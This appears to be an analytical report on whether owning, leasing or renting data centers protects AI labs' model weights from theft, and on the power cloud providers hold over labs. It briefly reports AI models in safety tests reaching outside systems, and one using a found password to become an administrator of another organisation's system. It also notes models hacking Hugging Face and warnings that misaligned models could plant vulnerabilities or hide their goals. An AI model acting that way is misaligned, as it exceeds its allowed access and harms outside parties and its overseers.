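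A lab can hire experienced managers, as Anthropic did when it recruited data center veterans from Google, but it has less control over who runs the companies it leases from. New companies in AI power and computing are too often naive about security, according to an analysis from Carnegie Mellon University, though this general judgment doesn't establish that any particular landlord is careless.

Hut 8, River Bend's developer, will have learned a good deal about power, cooling and keeping machines working from mining bitcoin. It probably learned less about defending against spies, because a bitcoin mine holds little that a foreign intelligence service would want to copy. Fluidstack is a young company, although its security chief contributed to the SL5 standard. Neither company has enough public history to judge its security.

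Smaller suppliers are exposed as well. Lee describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment for data centers. The information the hackers reached was financial, so the case is evidence that such suppliers get hacked, but not that anyone tampered with their products.

At a leased site, several companies may also share responsibility for security. If a technician at River Bend finds an unfamiliar device in a rack, it may be unclear whether Hut 8, Fluidstack, the owner of the chips or Anthropic should investigate, or who can stop the machines in the meantime. IAPS considers weaknesses where the duty to defend falls on several companies to be among the most urgent to fix. A contract can assign each duty to one company, but the companies then have to practice working together.

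A lab with one or two sites also sees fewer attacks than a hyperscaler with hundreds, so it has less experience of its own to learn from. IAPS recommends that AI companies and governments tell each other about breaches and near misses, which could help. But OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker had acted alone.

### Neighbors in the same building

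A lab that rents space in a colocation building may share it with companies from a rival state. Shah and Feldman report that colocation accounts for more than 90% of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity. American and Chinese companies sometimes rent space in the same buildings, and landlords rarely disclose who the other tenants are. Vacancies are close to zero, so customers tend to take whatever space they can find.

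Shah and Feldman worry that a tenant or technician who is regularly in the building could get past the keycard doors and cameras, then hide surveillance equipment near another company's rack or swap a component for one that secretly sends data out. Short-term local contractors often do the routine maintenance, so an unfamiliar face might not attract attention.

A neighbor might also learn about a model without touching the machines. Harris and Harris watched a live demonstration in which hackers worked out the architecture of a small AI model from the power its hardware used. This is much less than stealing a large model's weights. Harris and Harris think it plausible that some states can extract weights directly from such signals under certain conditions, but the public version of their study leaves out most of the evidence.

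Shah and Feldman imagine an American company training its most advanced models inches from a Chinese tenant's servers, but they don't give an example of a company stealing model weights this way. Training at that scale now tends to fill whole buildings. The danger of theft by another tenant is probably greater at the smaller installations that run finished models near their users, especially outside the United States. A copy of the weights there is worth as much to a thief as a copy at the main campus.

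Cloud customers also share data centers with other customers, and sometimes share the same physical machine. A lab that moves from a shared cloud to its own building gets away from most of them. If it moves to a shared colocation hall instead, it faces little risk from other customers' programs on its machines, but more risk from people near its racks.

A lab can ask for the right to know about other tenants and reject them, which is easiest before it signs the lease. That right could matter at the Theseus sites if the leases allow tenants other than Anthropic. The landlord may also get a new owner during a 20-year lease. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment can block a foreign buyer, but Shah and Feldman point out that American regulators have no such authority over sites abroad.

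A January 2025 rule would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman consider it effectively dead. A lab that wants this separation now has to get it by contract.

### What certificates leave out

Customers often judge a data center by its certificates. Two of the most common security assessments use ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service company's controls. FAI examined both, along with several NIST standards and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls, and found them useful for ordinary data centers but incomplete for sites that train AI.

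According to FAI, existing standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints, the files that regularly save the unfinished model during a long training run. Checkpoints let work resume after a machine fails, but each one is also a portable copy of the weights. A site might therefore pass its audit while its most valuable copies are in poorly guarded storage.

Ordinary security also relies on inspecting the traffic that enters and leaves a network. In a training cluster, most traffic moves between the chips, over a network that has no suitable place to inspect it. There may also be too much traffic for normal monitoring. When staff notice something odd, they may hesitate to isolate the machines because every lost hour of computing is expensive. Outside classified settings, standards rarely require enough protection against signals that leak from equipment.

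Certificates for the building mostly measure reliability. TIA, the American telecommunications industry association, runs a program that rates data centers at one of four levels, and it had issued more than 1,000 certifications by March 2026. Lee includes physical security among the features that TIA considers, along with power, cooling and backup equipment, but a high rating mainly means that the site should keep running. An addition for AI data centers, due in mid-2027, will cover cabling, cooling and electrical systems.

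NIST's July 2026 draft guidance covers the computing environment but leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and personnel to a separate effort that NIST is planning. A lab new to running data centers has the least experience in these omitted areas. IAPS recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and adds protection against state attackers in later stages. The NIST draft is at most a first step toward that standard.

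Without a settled standard, data centers usually take their security rules from customer contracts, according to Harris and Harris. A lab that is the only tenant can therefore set strict rules, but it has to know what to ask for, whereas a hyperscaler can reuse internal rules from earlier sites. For now, a lab could follow FAI's suggestion to start with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and add its own for checkpoints and management networks. Wiley Rein expects the finished NIST guidance to appear in contracts too, although it is voluntary.

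### Sites abroad

Running a site in another country adds risks that physical security can't remove. Brookings, in a project that Google's charitable arm supports, notes that a host government may have the legal power to demand data or change how a site operates. The government may also gain influence over the lab, because moving a large data center is slow and expensive. Staff and suppliers may also be harder to vet, and IAPS expects sites outside the West to be especially vulnerable.

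Physical attack is also a danger. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the Persian Gulf region. According to WilmerHale's guide, drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed damage to the structures and power supply, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more. Amazon's long experience of running data centers offered limited protection.

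Brookings doubts that reinforced buildings or air defenses can reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. Nobody appears to have stolen model weights during the strikes, so for a lab, the strikes are mainly a reason to keep enough computing capacity elsewhere to continue working if a site is hit.

### Which weaknesses fade?

Weaknesses that come from inexperience should shrink within a few years, as technicians learn what normal operation looks like, managers replace bad contractors, and the companies involved build a record that a lab can judge. But an implant installed during construction stays until someone finds it or replaces the equipment containing it. A lab will probably replace its servers every few years anyway, but the wiring and cooling pipes, along with any implant in them, may last for decades.

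A large campus can also stay partly under construction for a long time. Power for Camellia should arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032, so builders may still be working there years after the first machines start running. A lab could use separate entrances, networks and staff for the finished and unfinished areas, but it would have to keep them separate until construction ends.

Leasing creates weaknesses that last as long as the lease. The landlord needs access for repairs, several companies share responsibility, and a new owner may take over the building. Better contracts can reduce these problems, and buying the site would remove most of them. But buying it would do little to reduce the risks from the parts inside, which come from the same factories whether the lab owns the building, leases it or rents from a cloud provider.

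Adding a site may raise the overall risk of theft even if the new site is safer than the old ones. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period a state has a 10% chance of stealing the weights from a lab's cloud provider and a 5% chance of stealing them from its new data center. If the lab keeps weights at both and the chances are independent, the state has a 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%, chance of succeeding at least once. A lab that moves gradually will face both risks until it removes its most valuable weights from the cloud.

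## Which attacks does the choice of site leave untouched?

Owning the data center may not protect a lab from a thief who has the password of a researcher with access to the weights. It also does little to stop a thief who has found a flaw in the lab's own software or an employee willing to sell the weights, because the lab brings its software and employees to every site it uses.

### Sorting the attack routes

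RAND grouped its 38 attack vectors into nine categories by method, not by whether they depend on the site. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each category depends on who runs the data center.

| Category (number of vectors) | Does it matter who runs the site? | What stays the same at any site |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized physical access (7) | Mostly yes | Access to laptops and other devices elsewhere |
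| Unusual routes into data or networks (3) | Mostly yes | Wiretaps and leaking signals at the lab's offices |
| Supply-chain attacks (3) | Partly | Chips, firmware and outside code that the lab uses everywhere |
| Human intelligence (5) | Partly | The lab's own researchers, engineers and managers |
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Partly | Flaws in the lab's own programs |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Partly | Flaws in the lab's own login and key systems |
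| Compromising credentials (4) | Hardly | Trickery, password guessing, passwords left exposed |
| Bypassing the access control system (3) | Hardly | Wrong settings, forgotten copies, weaker ways to log in |
| Attacks specific to AI systems (5) | Hardly | Copying through the public interface, flaws in machine-learning software |

The two categories that depend mostly on the site contain 10 of the 38 vectors, and the three that hardly depend on it contain 12. These counts are a poor measure of risk, because one easy attack can matter more than five hard ones. The vectors that a new site would change most are among those RAND's experts disagreed about most. The experts agreed much more closely about ordinary digital attacks, which a new site would mostly not affect.

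Owning its data center protects a lab from some attacks on credentials. A lab that leaves a cloud provider no longer has to worry about the passwords of the provider's administrators, or about the kind of forged login that let Storm-0558 into Microsoft's email system. But the new site also needs administrators, and their passwords can be stolen too.

### Passwords, settings and code

Anthropic's safety tests recently showed how digital attacks can develop. An outside testing partner left the internet connection on, despite instructions to keep it off. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, four models reached real computer systems as a result, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them, an early version, was trying to finish an impossible task when it found a stored password. It used this to become an administrator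 of another organization's system, then obtained more credentials.

Misconfiguration, an exposed password and privilege escalation are three separate attack vectors on RAND's list, and none of them depended on who owned a building in these tests. The tests did not involve stealing weights, however, and the systems the models entered belonged to outsiders.

Attackers can also exploit flaws in the lab's own software. A lab will use much the same software to load, serve and test its models wherever the machines are, so moving to its own data center doesn't remove those flaws. Some flaws are specific to AI systems. For example, a customer might write a request that makes the software around the model run the customer's code.

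AI models now write much of this software. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could introduce vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. A misaligned model would resemble an insider who works at every site at once. The warning describes a possibility and isn't evidence that a model has planted such a flaw.

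RAND points out that most people who use a model's weights don't need to read the whole file. Whether it owns or rents its data center, a lab can therefore make them work through an interface that lets them run the model but not copy the weights. In a rented cloud, the lab would also need confidential computing to keep out the provider's administrators.

### The lab's own staff and offices

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, although they disagreed about much else. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that someone might take a job there under a false identity to obtain its secrets, or that outsiders might pressure its employees into sharing them. RAND lists both methods, calling them "candidate placement" and "extortion".

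Moving to a new site replaces the technicians and guards but not the research team. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The strictest of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, which would be less than 1% of Anthropic's staff. A lab can set that limit without moving its servers. If it doesn't, every account it has approved can still reach the weights, however well guarded the campus is.

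The offices need protection as well. A hidden camera might record someone typing a password, and a thief might even find model weights, which Thiergart said sometimes sat on researchers' laptops. Anthropic said in an October 2024 policy that it would begin sweeping its offices for hidden devices, NBC DFW reported. These sweeps look for devices already installed, so they do little to stop an employee from photographing a screen with a phone.

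### Ideas in people's heads

The choice of data center matters least for protecting ideas, such as better training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways of obtaining them. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence (gathering information from people) as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Employees may also reveal ideas accidentally, for example in a conference talk. An egress limit that would delay the theft of model weights for months doesn't protect ideas, because they can be short enough to state in a sentence.

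Such ideas can greatly reduce the computing a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, it halves three times in two years, so a developer with the newer methods would need only an eighth as much. A spy would probably gain less than this, since rivals can already read published methods and would need to steal only the unpublished ones.

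The main defense is compartmentalization, dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At the two highest levels of protection, a lab might also have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication and put them in isolated, shielded offices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these rules to interfere with daily work more than the equivalent rules for protecting model weights do.

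They also accept that a lab might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights but only the second level for its ideas, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. A lab that moves into a secure campus but leaves its office security unchanged would be making roughly this choice, perhaps unintentionally.

### Copying a model through its public interface

A competitor can copy many of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, usually through distillation. The competitor sends the model many questions through its API, the interface that lets customers' programs use it, then trains a second model to give similar answers. With enough varied examples, the second model picks up much of the first one's behavior and can answer questions the competitor never asked.

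A distilled model has its own weights and can have a different architecture, so the copier needs only the original model's outputs and doesn't have to know how it works inside. RAND lists distillation separately from model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the original model from its answers.

Limits on outgoing data offer little protection here. Suppose someone copying a model wants a million answers of 1,000 tokens each. At four bytes per token, that is 4 gigabytes of text, compared with 1.4 terabytes for the large weights file described earlier. A site that sends out a million tokens per second would produce that much text in under 17 minutes. Even a cap of 10 gigabytes a day would let all the answers through, and the site can't simply block the traffic, because it exists to send answers to customers.

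Anthropic says that third parties have tried to copy its models, including by distillation through systematic API queries. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter article on the prospectus, lists this among the company's China-related risks. Anthropic is concerned that a copier could sell a similar product for less and leave out the safety controls. But the article doesn't name any Chinese developer involved or give the number of queries or accounts. It is evidence that Anthropic sees distillation as a real threat, but much weaker evidence of how much anyone has copied.

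A lab can look for accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions, limit how much each account can ask, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning so that someone copying the model has less to train on. These defenses depend on the lab's knowledge of its customers and can be used in any data center. They are also imperfect. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that third parties had circumvented its export-compliance controls.

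States can also use a lab's model in attacks without stealing its weights or distilling a copy. Anthropic says that in September 2025 it detected a hacking group using its Claude Code programming tool to attack about 30 targets, a few of them successfully. Anthropic believes the Chinese state supports the group.

Weight theft is still worse for the lab than distillation in two ways. The thief gets the original model, whereas a distilled copy learns only from the original's answers. The lab also can't disable stolen weights, but it can close an account it suspects of distillation.

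### The number of copies

Every provider whose machines run a model needs a copy of its weights. Anthropic has large computing contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, according to thezvi. It also has one with SpaceX, and expected to receive the full capacity under that contract in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The contracts don't show which versions of Claude each company holds, but a lab that runs its newest model on all its suppliers' machines has to trust each of them with the weights.

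RAND counts extra, less secure copies of a model as a separate attack vector. A thief needs only one copy, and the lab can't undo the theft. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a lab keeps its newest weights with eight hosts, and each host has an independent 2% chance per year of having them stolen. The chance of a theft from at least one host is 1 − 0.98<sup>8</sup>, or about 14.9%. Now suppose the lab opens its own site, where the chance of theft is only 1%.

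| Where the lab keeps its newest weights | Yearly chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Eight rented hosts | 14.9% |
| Eight rented hosts and the owned site | 15.8% |
| Seven rented hosts and the owned site | 14.1% |
| One rented host only | 2% |
| The owned site only | 1% |

Replacing one of the hosts with a site that is twice as safe lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. Nearly all of the possible improvement comes from removing the other copies, and the lab could get most of it by keeping the weights with a single cloud provider. Moving that remaining copy to an owned site would then lower the risk from 2% to 1%.

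A lab that keeps the weights at one site needs enough machines there to serve everyone who wants the newest model, and if the site loses power, nobody can use that model. A lab short of computing will be tempted to send the weights wherever it can find spare chips. It would be easier to keep a model at one site during training and testing, then allow more copies when it goes on sale. A lab could also keep a particularly dangerous model there permanently and sell only weaker models through other hosts.

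#### When the risks are not independent

The calculation assumes that the eight risks are independent, but they aren't. Anthropic, for example, uses its own software to divide work among chips at different providers. If a lab uses the same software and the same key service everywhere, one flaw could expose all eight copies. One engineer with access to all eight copies could also expose them.

Suppose about half of each host's 2% risk comes from such a shared weakness. Each year there is then a 1% chance of theft through that weakness and a separate 1% chance at each host. The overall risk is 1 − 0.99<sup>9</sup>, or about 8.6%, which is lower than 14.9% because the shared risk counts once instead of eight times.

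But the shared 1% risk would remain even if the lab moved its only copy to a site with perfect physical security and guards who couldn't be bribed. Extra copies therefore add somewhat less risk than the first calculation suggests, and a more secure building removes less. The larger the share of risk that comes from the lab's own software and staff, the more the lab gains by addressing those first.

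A thief who breaks into one host may also learn how the lab's systems work and find passwords that are valid at another. The second attack would then be easier than the first, whatever the second host's own security record.

### Which attackers do the labs expect to stop?

Anthropic says that its ASL-3 standard of May 2025 is meant to protect against non-state attackers, not states, and that the level below it covers only opportunistic attempts to steal the weights.

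On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard further by amending a footnote. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the amended version excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. A skilled employee who steals the weights for money, with no state involved, may therefore fall outside the standard too. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees and industrial spies, so ASL-3 appears to require less protection against insiders than SL3 does, despite the similar name. Anthropic's note on the amendment leaves unclear whether a cloud provider's technician counts as an insider, which matters for a lab that rents its data centers.

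When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it said that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible to implement and that the company had been working to improve the safeguards ever since. A company can implement every listed measure without knowing whether they would stop a capable thief.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is more promising on outside checks. It covers how to publish and redact risk reports, how to select external reviewers, and what access to give them. How much this helps with weight security will depend on whether the reviewers can examine the defenses themselves or only Anthropic's description of them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, withholds judgment on whether the February rewrite will do more good than harm, because that depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes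 and on whether other companies use them as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's prospectus names nation-states, state-sponsored groups and insiders as possible attackers, according to CBS News. It also describes the company's weights as high-value targets for state espionage, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before going public. The warnings therefore don't amount to an admission that Anthropic's defenses would fail.

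Anthropic's actions are better evidence than its warnings. It delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft of the weights and other intellectual property, Hindustan Times reports. Pauses like this can delay revenue and let competitors get ahead, so Anthropic probably considered its existing protections inadequate for that model. The delay doesn't show which attackers the improved protections could stop.

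OpenAI has its own safety framework. Anthropic says OpenAI adopted somewhat similar standards within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy in 2023. OpenAI has said that a former researcher's claims about software flaws appeared outdated, but that statement doesn't commit it to preventing theft by any class of attacker. In 2026, OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Because the pause was a response to its own models' behavior, it is only indirect evidence of how well OpenAI guards its weights against thieves.

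All of these are the companies' own accounts of their security. NCC Group, an outside firm, reviewed Amazon's Nitro System, but its review covered the design of Amazon's cloud servers, not any lab's passwords, software or staff.

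## What power does a cloud provider hold over a lab that rents from it?

Even if a cloud provider keeps a lab's weights perfectly secure, it can still have a good deal of power over the lab. It might give scarce machines to someone else, raise prices when a contract ends, or forbid the lab to sell its models through another cloud. Much of the evidence comes from contract terms and warnings to investors, which show that a provider could use this power but not that it has. The main exception is Microsoft, which held OpenAI to exclusive terms for years.

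### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019. By June 2026 it had paid $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The partnership also made Microsoft's cloud, Azure, OpenAI's only source of new computing capacity.

An exclusive contract gives a cloud provider power over a lab by preventing the lab from renting elsewhere. When computing capacity is scarce, that leaves the lab with little bargaining power, even if the provider never threatens it. OpenAI seems to have needed permission from Microsoft, its cloud provider, even to build its own data centers. When the companies loosened their exclusivity terms in January 2025, as OpenAI announced Stargate, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it "has approved OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity, primarily for research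 and training".

Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, which meant OpenAI could go to another supplier only if Microsoft declined the business. This is weaker than exclusivity but still puts the tenant at a disadvantage. A rival cloud has less reason to prepare a serious bid if Microsoft can take the deal at the last moment, and Microsoft learns early what its tenant is planning. Neither company appears to have disclosed how often Microsoft used the right.

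Microsoft also remained the only cloud provider that could sell access to OpenAI's models through an API. According to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft said this exclusivity, its access to OpenAI's technology and revenue sharing would continue under a contract running to 2030.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of OpenAI and gave up its right of first refusal. This freed OpenAI to buy cloud services elsewhere, but in exchange it promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft received $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, including shared revenue as well as cloud bills. At that rate, OpenAI would need more than ten years to spend $250 billion.

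Some of Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI depended on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most human work, had been achieved, which a panel would have to verify. According to a summary by the computing specialist Lockwood, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Most of the AGI conditions were gone by April 2026, when the companies amended the contract again.

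| Term | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | Microsoft has first refusal | OpenAI may buy anywhere but promises Azure $250 billion | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
| Sale of models through an API | Azure only | Azure only, until AGI or 2032 | Any cloud, though products reach Azure first |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Access until 2030 | Partly exclusive, until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
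| Revenue sharing | Both companies pay | OpenAI can stop paying at AGI | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |

The API dispute is the best evidence of a provider using its power over a lab. Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights* notes that the partnership's earlier terms limited the ability of Amazon and other clouds to offer OpenAI's models directly. Businesses that kept their data in Amazon's cloud and preferred to buy AI there were more likely to choose a competitor such as Claude. OpenAI lost some of those sales, and owning data centers would not have recovered them.

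A deal with Amazon probably did more to end the restriction. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a multi-year partnership with Amazon, which said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft first defended the existing contract. When OpenAI announced its new funding and partners, the two companies issued a joint statement on Microsoft's blog saying that the announcements did not change the October terms. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends* alludes to a possible Microsoft lawsuit over the Amazon deal. Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter on April 27 by agreeing that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud.

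Microsoft still has a good position with OpenAI. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's products will ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. OpenAI must also keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, even if it reaches AGI before then.

OpenAI therefore gained most of its freedom through contracts. It owned no working data center at any of these three dates. Its capacity outside Azure came from companies such as Oracle, and Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had cloud deals with Amazon and Google before the April amendment. OpenAI's plans to build data centers may still have helped in the negotiations. Stargate had wealthy backers, so Microsoft had reason to believe that OpenAI would find computing capacity elsewhere. But Microsoft may also have been relieved not to pay for all of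 that capacity itself, and the public record doesn't show which reason mattered more.

### Suppliers that are also competitors

Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so none of them controls all its computing. It still warns investors about all three, CNA reports, describing them as investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors at once, with incentives that "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

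The most immediate concern is that cloud providers may give themselves first claim on scarce chips. Anthropic says the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini. A contract covers only the capacity a lab has already reserved. If demand for Claude grows faster than expected, Anthropic has to ask for more machines from companies that also want them for their own models. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". When demand exceeds its capacity, it buys short-term computing, which usually costs more per unit, according to Tom's Hardware.

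Even reserved capacity can arrive late. Anthropic can drop the undelivered parts of its Microsoft contract, but that only saves money and doesn't get it any chips. A hyperscaler also has the power to take promised machines away from a lab, though there seems to be no public case of one doing so.

#### Price

A provider can raise its price most easily when a contract ends, because by then the lab has adapted its software to the provider's machines and moving would take time. Anthropic warns that a supplier might curtail, reprice or end its access to computing. But its main contracts with Google and Microsoft run until 2033 and the one with Amazon until 2036, so it will be years before anyone can see how the providers behave at the big renewals.

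These long contracts also make it harder for Anthropic to leave. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," it told investors, and similar terms apply to Amazon. If Anthropic moved so much work from Google's cloud to its own leased site in 2028 that its spending fell below the minimum, it would pay for both the new site and the Google machines it no longer used. These minimum payments are already in force, so they limit Anthropic's independence more definitely than a price rise that might come in 2033.

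#### What the provider can see

Anthropic says its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and its need for computing, which "could inform their competitive strategies". A provider can gain this insight without reading the lab's data, because it bills the lab and so knows how many chips the lab uses and when. A sudden order for a large block of connected machines may suggest a new training run is about to start. A cloud provider that resells the lab's models might also learn which customers buy them and how fast usage is growing.

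It is hard to know whether any provider has used what it learns from hosting a lab against that lab. A product manager who has seen a rival's usage figures might make a better guess about what to build next, and nobody outside would notice. Anthropic divides its work among several providers, which helps somewhat because each one sees only part of the total, but a data center that Anthropic controlled would keep more of this information private.

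#### Shares

Cloud providers Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic, but their shares don't let them direct it. Their stock has no votes, according to thezvi, while a single share held collectively by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

Providers have gained more from the terms attached to their investments. In April 2026 Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. If Amazon invests the full $25 billion, it will get at least four dollars in orders for every dollar it invests, and it will keep the shares. OpenAI made a similar promise to spend $250 billion on Azure, alongside a settlement over Microsoft's stake. These deals clearly show that investment and large purchases go together, though Anthropic might well have bought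 much of that computing anyway.

A provider that owns shares in a lab also has a reason to want the lab to succeed. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income before tax in the second quarter of 2026, mainly from its investment in Anthropic. Amazon would therefore hurt its own financial results if it damaged Anthropic's business.

#### The shop window

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their cloud customers and take a cut. Tom's Hardware calculated that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. Partner fees were therefore at most 19 cents per dollar on average. The cut on sales made through a cloud could be higher, because the average includes Anthropic's direct sales.

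A provider could raise its cut of the lab's sales through its cloud or recommend its own model more prominently. Providers clearly do charge these fees, but there is no comparable evidence that they steer customers away from Claude. Owning a data center gives a lab little protection against either, since a business that prefers to buy everything through Amazon will keep doing so wherever the model runs.

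### Renting from SpaceX

Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's Colossus clusters is a clearer case of renting from a rival. SpaceX trains the Grok models, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in February 2026. Three months later, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and soon added part of Colossus II.

The terms for ending this deal have changed with each version. SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus allowed either company to leave on 90 days' notice. Musk then described a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote, adding that if computing became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point", according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six-month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. He also promised a "reasonable off-ramp". Under the final prospectus,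 in June, neither side could give notice during the first three months.

By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had amended the agreements. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. Under the terms in Anthropic's prospectus, neither company can give notice until the initial periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice, so the earliest exits fall between early April and the end of June 2027, depending on the agreement and the exact dates. Anthropic gained a few more months of certainty, but its monthly payment at full capacity rose from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion.

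Anthropic and SpaceX have the same right to end their contracts on 90 days' notice, but in a shortage that right gives far more power to SpaceX, which owns the chips. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked in May why SpaceX hadn't published the contracts, SpaceX answered that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to other customers because of the shortage. Anthropic couldn't replace SpaceX so quickly. It has linked its recent growth to computing that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, which is much longer than the notice period. If chips became plentiful, Anthropic would have the advantage, because it could leave for a cheaper supplier and SpaceX would have to find other customers for the clusters.

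Anthropic will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for computing. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, well above the $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing in the second quarter of 2026.

SpaceX might also use the short notice period to raise the price. From early 2027, it can ask for more money and give notice if Anthropic refuses, instead of waiting until 2029. Its prices already appear high. Under the June terms, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or roughly $3,800 a month per GPU. SpaceX's finance chief told investors in October that new computing was paying for itself in less than a year, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. He was speaking about new capacity in general, but three years of rent at such prices would cover the cost of the machines more than three times.

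Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has so far used its right to end the rental. On November 11, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X, claiming that the rental wouldn't continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice, and Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 had kept the same terms.

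### Pressure from the government

A government can also pressure a lab by threatening the companies that host it. Early in 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use Claude, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to anintent, citing Fortune, Anthropic sued to reverse the designation, which could put billions of dollars of its revenue at risk.

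Anthropic risked losing more than military sales. Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Defense Department, so under a literal reading they would have had to choose between the department and Anthropic. If they had chosen the department, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing and one of its main ways to reach customers, without the government acting directly against either.

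All three cloud providers read the designation more narrowly and said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work outside the Defense Department. Their later contracts are stronger evidence that the designation didn't cut Anthropic off. Amazon made its new investment in April, and Microsoft's long contract with Anthropic began in November, so Anthropic's largest suppliers became more closely tied to it over the following months.

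This is only one case, and the providers had unusually strong reasons to resist. They had invested heavily in Anthropic and are too large for the department to replace easily. A smaller provider that earned most of its money from defense work might have dropped Anthropic within days. Owning a data center would have given Anthropic partial protection at best, because many chipmakers and data center operators also sell to the military.

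### What the providers supplied, and what they could lose

The labs accepted these terms because they got a lot in return. Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023, long before anyone could be sure the investment would pay off. Fortune (2026) puts Anthropic's value at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion a little over a year later. At the earlier valuation, Anthropic would have struggled to pay for gigawatts of capacity on its own. OpenAI, which was larger at the time, found in 2025 that lenders preferred a tenant like Oracle.

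Providers also supplied computing capacity faster than the labs could have built it. After the SpaceX deal, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits for paid plans and raised API limits for its Opus models, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. By comparison, the first hall at River Bend won't open until spring 2027.

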